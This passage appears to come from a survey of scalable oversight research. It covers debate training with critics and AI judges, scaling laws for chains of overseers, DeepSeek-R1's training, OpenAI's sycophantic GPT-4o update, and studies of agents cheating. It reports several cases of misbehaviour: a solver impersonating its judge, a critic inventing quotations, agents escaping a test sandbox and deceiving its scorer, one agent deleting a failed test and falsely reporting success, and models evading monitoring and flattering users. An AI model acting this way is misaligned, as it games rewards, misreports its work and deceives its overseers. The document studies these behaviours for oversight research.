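Accuracy also took longer to peak when training included a critic, because the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two roles stable and used only half of each batch to train the solver.

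#### What the solver learned

Without a critic, the solver learned to put fake comments from the judge or critic in its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The solver also took unexplained shortcuts, adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though the judge had not changed.

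With a critic, the impersonation did not appear. The solver still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but the critic pointed out skipped steps and the judge kept checking the mathematics.

Training on the true answers raised the reward much more on the training problems than on held-back ones. With the AI judge, the two rewards stayed closer together. Kenton and colleagues suggest this may be because tricks like impersonation generalise more easily than mathematical skill, since they work on every problem while the mathematics has to fit each one. The smaller gap partly reflects the policy learning to convince the judge, so it is not clear evidence of better mathematical learning.

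Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge chose between two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy hacked it faster. Asking for short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper. The second result counts somewhat against the idea that small steps are easier to check, although the format may have hindered the solver's reasoning.

The researchers also tested a solver whose prompt told it to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and peak accuracy was close to that of the normal runs, with or without a critic. They note that this is a mild test, because an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a learned goal.

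### When the critic fools the judge

The critic earns reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. The judge favoured long texts, so in preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem. The solver's accuracy then collapsed.

Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits worked, but a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that critics normally learn to hack in this kind of training unless something restrains them.

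The limits did not make the critic honest. The usual instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. Instead, it quibbled over ambiguous wording and, according to the commentary, used bold type and capital letters to insist on a "catastrophic" flaw. The researchers accept some dishonesty in principle. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case regardless of the facts, and they judge the method by the solver's answers.

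#### The contrast with Wells and colleagues

Around the same time, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic in a similar way. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the hacking got worse.

These two findings can occur together. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge wrongly rejects most correct solutions, but they still earn four times as much reward on average as wrong ones, so training favours them.

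Kenton and colleagues explain the difference mainly by the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues used easier problems. Before any training, their policy could mostly solve the problems and their judge could mostly assess the solutions. A critic then has few real errors to find and gains little from getting better at finding them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team artificially weakened its policy by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The policy that Kenton and colleagues trained still had much to learn in both roles.

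That explanation is plausible, but no experiment has isolated it from the other differences in models, training methods and rules. Kenton and colleagues' own critic took over on hard problems when its critiques had no length limit.

#### Weaker judges and rebuttals

To make the judge depend more on the debate, Kenton and colleagues stopped it from reasoning in private and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the policy hacked the judge faster than it had before these limits. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) finds the same tendency among judges from one family of models, but does not cleanly test a judge weaker than the policy.

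A critic helped the weakened judge, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped further. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with only a critic. The reply made no difference for the normal judge.

The arguments got worse against the weakened judge, with the critic inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The solver replied in capital letters and made accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to mathematical detail when it read the solver's reply, and its verdicts were more reliable. The researchers call this a tentatively positive sign, but say they had hoped for better behaviour from both roles.

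#### Knowing the answer and convincing the judge

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the critic had failed to improve because it couldn't recognise errors. They froze the solver and trained the critic with the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict.

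The policy could therefore recognise many errors that it struggled to prove to the judge. Saunders and colleagues similarly found that models detected flaws that they left out of their critiques. The policy may have struggled because the judge gave inconsistent verdicts or stuck to its first opinion.

### When a critic improves the verdicts

Elasky and colleagues studied judges' verdicts without training a policy on them. In each of five pairs of models, the stronger model proposed and defended an answer, and the weaker one judged it. They measured how much the verdicts improved when the stronger model also played a critic. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

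They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. They also examined samples of the judge's correct verdicts to see how often it had checked the answer for itself.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
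| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | No significant gain | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | No significant gain | 67% | 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions, because the judge then did better without the critic.

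In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critique to read, tending to summarise the critic's opinion instead. Because both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

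Training on feedback assumes that judging an answer is easier than producing one. This was true of the stronger model in all five pairs, which scored 76% to 91% as a checker and 60% to 74% as a solver. But the critic didn't help in two of those pairs, so easier judging is not enough, and the assistant must also have knowledge that the judge lacks.

When the critic helped, it did so mainly by reducing how often the judge accepted wrong answers. That rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected correct answers about as often as before. Accepting fewer wrong answers matters more for training than rejecting fewer correct ones, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it.

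Further rounds of argument did not help the judge, which gave the same verdict with or without them 94% to 99% of the time. The critic's first message already included its assessment of the answer and the reasons for it, which was enough for a judge that checked them. Later messages also did not help in the pairs where the judge had learned nothing from the first.

This is consistent with the benefit of a reply in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the answer and did not train it to win, so it had less incentive to bluff. A reply may be more useful against a critic that has learned to bluff in training. The discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the forum version of the work, also raises the possibility that a critic from the same model family as the judge shares the judge's blind spots.

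### Does the critic need training?

Training both roles is expensive, so Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment tested the idea more cheaply in *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), imitating the effect of training by selecting from many samples. For each question, they collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and had a weak judge score the results.

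Suppose the judge gives solution A 0.9 after a weak critique and 0.3 after the strongest one, and gives solution B 0.7 and 0.6. If the critic is equally likely to write either critique, A averages 0.6 and B averages 0.65. If the critic always picks its strongest critique, A gets 0.3 and B gets 0.6. The solver should choose B in both cases, but the better critic widens B's lead from 0.05 to 0.3.

On programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the solver's success with the judge but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic fixed this problem, but choosing the most damaging critiques brought no significant further gain. On logic puzzles, selecting by the judge's score improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy on code and puzzles but lowered it on mathematical proofs.

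Kenton and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about training the critic. In their preliminary runs, a critic that stayed fixed while the solver learned did no better than having no critic. Picking from a few dozen solutions to a single question may expose a weakness in the judge, but training also lets the solver develop one trick across thousands of questions, as it did when it learned to impersonate the judge. A fixed critic may therefore be good enough when solutions are only being picked, but fail when the solver is being trained.

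Arcadia Alignment does not rule out a benefit from a stronger critic. The main results cover only 28 questions, the debaters could not reason in private, and the estimates became noisier as the selection grew stricter. The model calls also cost about $500 per question.

### Chains of overseers

All three schemes rely on a chain in which each trusted model helps to oversee a stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how likely such a chain is to hold. They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to evade it, and rate both with the Elo system from chess:

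probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_model − E_overseer) / 400))

The researchers took general ability scores from a public ranking of chatbots and fitted lines showing how skill in each game changes with general ability. If every step has to succeed, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

Using more steps makes each gap smaller but adds more chances of failure. Suppose the final model's general ability is 400 points above the first overseer's, and skill in the game rises point for point with general ability.

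| Number of steps | Overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability | Neither side has an advantage at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

So a chain of overseers helps only if the game favours the overseer to begin with, and even then it can be too long.

Engels and colleagues applied the method to four games with a gap of 400 points. With the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success was 13.5% for Mafia (finding a secret saboteur in a group), 10.0% for spotting a backdoor hidden in a program, and 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape. Debate reached 51.7%, close to the 50% a judge would get by guessing between two debaters.

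The trend in debate is more encouraging than that figure. Better judges won more often on the main set of questions, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the backdoor game, by contrast, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did, mainly because stronger attackers more often wrote backdoors that worked. A working backdoor from a stronger model was no harder to detect.

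These numbers aren't forecasts for real systems. The researchers prompted the models to deceive, no overseer trained the model above it, and only single steps were tested, with the results for multiple steps calculated from those. The calculation multiplies the chances for each step, which assumes that steps fail independently. The result can be misleading if one trick works on every overseer in the chain, as the invented usage policy worked on several judges.

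### How a trained critic compares with the three schemes

A critic trained by debate does the job of one assistant in recursive reward modelling. Kenton and colleagues' experiment is therefore some evidence for a single level of that scheme, but it differs in three ways:

- The overseer is a fixed AI model. In recursive reward modelling it is a person, who can notice a new trick and start marking it down.
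- The critic's reward is the opposite of the solver's. Leike and colleagues would train an assistant on people's judgements of how well it does its own job, so a critic that invented quotations would lose reward when people noticed.
- No reward model learns from people. The AI judge's verdicts are the reward, and people set the rules of the debate and audit the results.

The second difference matters most for adding further levels. A critic that bluffs can still be useful if only the solver's answers count, but it would make a poor assistant for the next level, where the overseer has to rely on what it reports.

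The experiment is in one respect closer to approval-based amplification, because the policy being rewarded also helps the judge. The judge and its critic together form a weak version of Amp(M), in which an AI replaces the person.

None of these experiments tests imitative amplification. No training run published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare imitating an amplified model with maximising its ratings on the same tasks. Kenton and colleagues' mathematics problems would suit such a comparison. The weak model could write solutions with the policy's help. One copy of the policy could learn to imitate those solutions, while another learned from the weak model's assisted verdicts. Checking both copies against the true answers would then show whether imitation limits accuracy more than reward hacking does.

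## What deployed systems show

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented use of the three schemes in production at a frontier laboratory, but leading developers do use some of their ingredients, such as AI judges that score answers and fast models that learn from the output of slower systems. Developers' accounts of this training cover much larger models than most of the experiments described so far, but rarely include tests that vary one ingredient at a time.

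### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the usual pattern in 2022 of training on demonstrations first and comparisons second. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, explains the reasons for this order. Demonstrations teach the model basic skills, such as replying in grammatical sentences. Reinforcement learning then trains it towards broader goals, such as brief and engaging replies, and needs fewer human labels.

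In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes training ChatGPT's models in the same order. The demonstrations may now come from existing models as well as people, and the reward combines many signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

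### Reinforcement learning with no demonstrations

DeepSeek tried leaving out the first stage when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It took DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only to predict text from web pages and e-books, and went straight to reinforcement learning on problems in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic. A program supplied the reward. It gave 1 for a mathematics problem if the final answer matched the known one and 0 otherwise, and it ran a set of tests on programming problems. A second reward, with equal weight, checked only that the model had marked off its reasoning from its answer. Guo and colleagues used no learned reward model at this stage because they had found that models in training learn to exploit reward models when the training is large-scale.

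For each question, the policy writes 16 answers, and training compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean correctness reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all have an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing about correctness from that question.

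On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%, well above the average for human competitors. The answers also became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had rewarded the policy for re-examining its steps. "Wait" became common only after about step 8,000 of 10,400, and the researchers doubled the length limit at step 8,200, so the higher limit may explain part of the late change.

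Guo and colleagues had suspected that human demonstrations would limit the model, because people's written solutions often leave out reflection and checking. R1-Zero partly supports this, since it learned to reflect and check its work without demonstrations. But its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. The researchers credit this text with enabling the model to produce plausible attempts that reinforcement learning could select from.

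The experiment also provides little evidence about tasks that are hard to judge. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement learning data because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct.

### Why DeepSeek brought demonstrations back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response, and its reward did nothing to discourage this. The model was also weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore began training its next model, DeepSeek-R1, with a few thousand demonstrations.

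R1-Zero supplied most of the content of the demonstrations. The researchers sampled several of its answers to each problem and kept those that were correct and readable. People rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. Guo and colleagues say they chose this style mainly for commercial reasons, because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. They also acknowledge that it may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

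| Stage of training | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | IF-Eval (following instructions) | ArenaHard (preferred by an AI judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| Base model trained on a few thousand demonstrations | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| Base model retrained on 800,000 demonstrations | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
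| R1: further reinforcement learning, with reward models added | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

Training on the first demonstrations produced a model that followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME. The researchers attribute the lower score to the small number of demonstrations. Later training stages made up the difference on AIME, but not on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where R1-Zero scored 88.1% and the finished R1 scored 78.8%.

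DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language. In a test on a smaller model, this worked but made the model slightly worse at programming. Rewarding only correct answers may therefore produce slightly better answers with reasoning that people find harder to follow. This matters for oversight because an overseer may have to rely on the reasoning when no program can check the answer.

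In the last stage, DeepSeek used reward models for writing and general questions. The reward model for helpfulness was trained on 66,000 comparisons by the language model DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner. They used preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the reward kept rising while the policy got worse at competitive programming.

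The ArenaHard score rose by 17 points in this stage, but the gain is hard to interpret because DeepSeek-V3 had made its comparisons using ArenaHard's prompt format, and ArenaHard also uses a language model to judge responses. The policy may have become more helpful or learned to produce responses that AI judges rate highly.

DeepSeek used more reinforcement learning where answers could be judged more reliably. It trained R1-Zero for more than 10,000 steps on problems whose answers a program could check. For tasks without a reliable reward, it used human-annotated demonstrations and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

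### Feedback from written principles and rubrics

Training on an AI judge's feedback has an earlier model in *Constitutional AI* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic. People write a list of principles, and AI applies them:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers requests that invite harmful replies.
2. The model criticises each answer in the light of one of the principles, then revises it.
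3. The developers train the model on the revised answers.
4. An AI compares pairs of new answers and picks the one that fits the principles better.
5. A reward model learns from these choices and from human comparisons of helpfulness, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on it.

The first three steps resemble imitative amplification. The model drafts, criticises and revises an answer, which takes longer than answering at once, and then learns to give the revised answer immediately. The last two steps are closer to approval-based amplification, with an AI as the rater. Unlike in the original schemes, no person checks the AI's judgement of how harmless each answer is.

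A *rubric* turns general principles into a checklist for one task. For a summary of the inquiry's report, the publisher might give three points for stating the main finding, three for inventing no quotations, two for reporting dissenting opinions and one for staying under 500 words. A summary that omits only the dissenting opinions scores 7 out of 9. Like recursive reward modelling, a rubric splits the evaluation into parts, but the judge still needs the report to check everything except the word count.

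*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys current versions of this approach. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses explicit criteria for success and tool use, both to prepare training data and to train the policy. The RaR method derives a rubric for each prompt from an expert's answer or another strong reference, so it may still need someone who can do the task. Rubicon combines criteria written by people and by models, and defends against tricks that policies use repeatedly. In SSR-Zero, one model translates texts and also scores the translations.

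A model that writes its own rubric can score well by choosing criteria that any answer would meet. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) trains a model to write a rubric and then an answer. To discourage trivial criteria, the researchers also score the answer against a trusted rubric from another source, so the method still depends on someone else having decided what a good answer should contain.

### Learning from a slower system

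Most of the 800,000 demonstrations for R1 came from an intermediate version of the model. It attempted each reasoning problem several times, and Guo and colleagues kept only the correct answers, about 600,000 in all. They then trained the base model to produce such answers directly.

Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or 99.7%. With 16 attempts and a reliable checker, the model is far more accurate than with one attempt, and training on the selected answers can improve its accuracy on a single attempt.

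DeepSeek's method resembles imitative amplification, except that it did not need a person for each answer, because the reasoning problems had known answers. A program could check most of the model's answers against these, and DeepSeek-V3 compared some of the others with the reference answers.

DeepSeek then trained six smaller models on the same 800,000 examples. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), small models trained this way performed better than they would have with the reinforcement learning used on the large one. This is the closest that published work on a deployed system comes to directly comparing imitation with reward. Copying a stronger model can therefore be a better way to train a small one. But the teacher had learned much of its own skill through reward, so the result doesn't show how to obtain a teacher that is better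 than any existing model.

### When users became the judges

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Late on 27 April the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

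The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings probably made the shift worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. An invented example shows how a small change in the mixture can matter:

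| | Main reward | User rating | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Neither the main reward nor the users have changed, but training now favours flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small trial with users also went well, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a policy could do well in one because it was trained to earn good ratings. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to treat such problems as a reason to block a release.

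Myopic training would probably not have prevented this, since a single flattering response can immediately earn a good rating. An assistant might not have helped much either, because the assistants tested in earlier sections help people notice errors, and a user may notice flattery and still like it.

### How often deployed agents cheat

As Kenton and colleagues note, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) observed that reward hacking can lead to *emergent misalignment*, meaning misbehaviour beyond what the training rewarded. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. In the three schemes, such a model could give the overseer untrustworthy help.

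Automatic scorers can also fail. Faisal reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's scorer.

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. In one, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

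| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences may be due to chance, since Faisal's confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The large differences are probably real, and they occur between models from the same developer as well as between developers. But models may differ in their original training text, demonstrations, reward signals and safeguards, and we can't tell from the figures which of these made an agent more honest.

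*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. In the cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 11.4%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. CyberScoop reports that cheating was unrelated to a model's capability and that the researchers instead suspect training and alignment techniques. That is a reason to study the training signal, but AISI did not compare models that differed only in their training.

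A model's cheating rate can also change without further training, so a single percentage for each model partly reflects the test conditions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models working in teams. When agents learned that the team would accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% cheated.

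These results also suggest that, in assisted oversight, assistants that share a record of past attempts may copy rejected cheats from it.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then told the user that it had converted the tests. An overseer who read only the agent's summary would have rewarded the agent.

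### Assisted oversight in developers' plans

In 2023 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, told Filan that his team aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI by mid-2027. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability and have it do most of the remaining alignment work. To train such a system, Leike expected to extend human feedback with scalable oversight methods, including recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification.

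Leike wanted to give the automated researcher small, well-defined tasks. A person could reward a proposed experiment for looking promising, without waiting for the project to finish. This is close to the myopic approval described earlier. He also mentioned OpenAI's work on rewarding each step of a mathematical solution, but found it very unclear whether this could compete in the long run with rewarding only the final result. R1-Zero's later results show that rewarding only final answers can work well when a program can check them.

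Developers' more recent statements give people a smaller part in individual judgements:

- Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek put their trust in hard questions, reliable automatic checkers and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. They hope that better reward models will eventually cover tasks such as writing.
- Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe using one generation of models to judge the next as a natural way for AI development to proceed. Theirs is a research paper, not a statement of how Google trains its products.
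- OpenAI describes a mixture of reward signals for ChatGPT, followed by automated tests, expert testers and trials with users. Its account includes no step in which an AI helps a person to judge the model's answers, although the company had tested such help with CriticGPT.

Competition may partly explain why deployed systems differ from Leike's plan. He told Filan that a company can accept a safer but less capable AI researcher for its own use because that system, unlike a chatbot, doesn't have to compete in a market. Developers might therefore use assisted oversight for internal research systems before products, and outsiders could not tell this from the products.

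### Why deployed models cannot rank the schemes

DeepSeek published far more detail about R1 than most companies do about their products, but the effects of the different parts of its training are still hard to separate. The final stage combined checked answers, AI preferences, safety labels and a reward for using one language. Each row of the earlier table differs from the one before it in the data, the reward or the starting model, and often in more than one of these.

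Other developers publish less. OpenAI says that the reward signals it chooses and their relative weights shape a model's behaviour, but its account of the GPT-4o update does not give the weights. If one model flatters people less than another, outsiders can't tell whether its developer used better judges, gave user ratings less weight or tested for flattery before release.

Although OpenAI could examine all of this for its own model, its explanation was tentative. Each change in the April update had looked beneficial when tested separately. Afterwards, the company could say only that the new user ratings, memory changes and fresher data may each have contributed.
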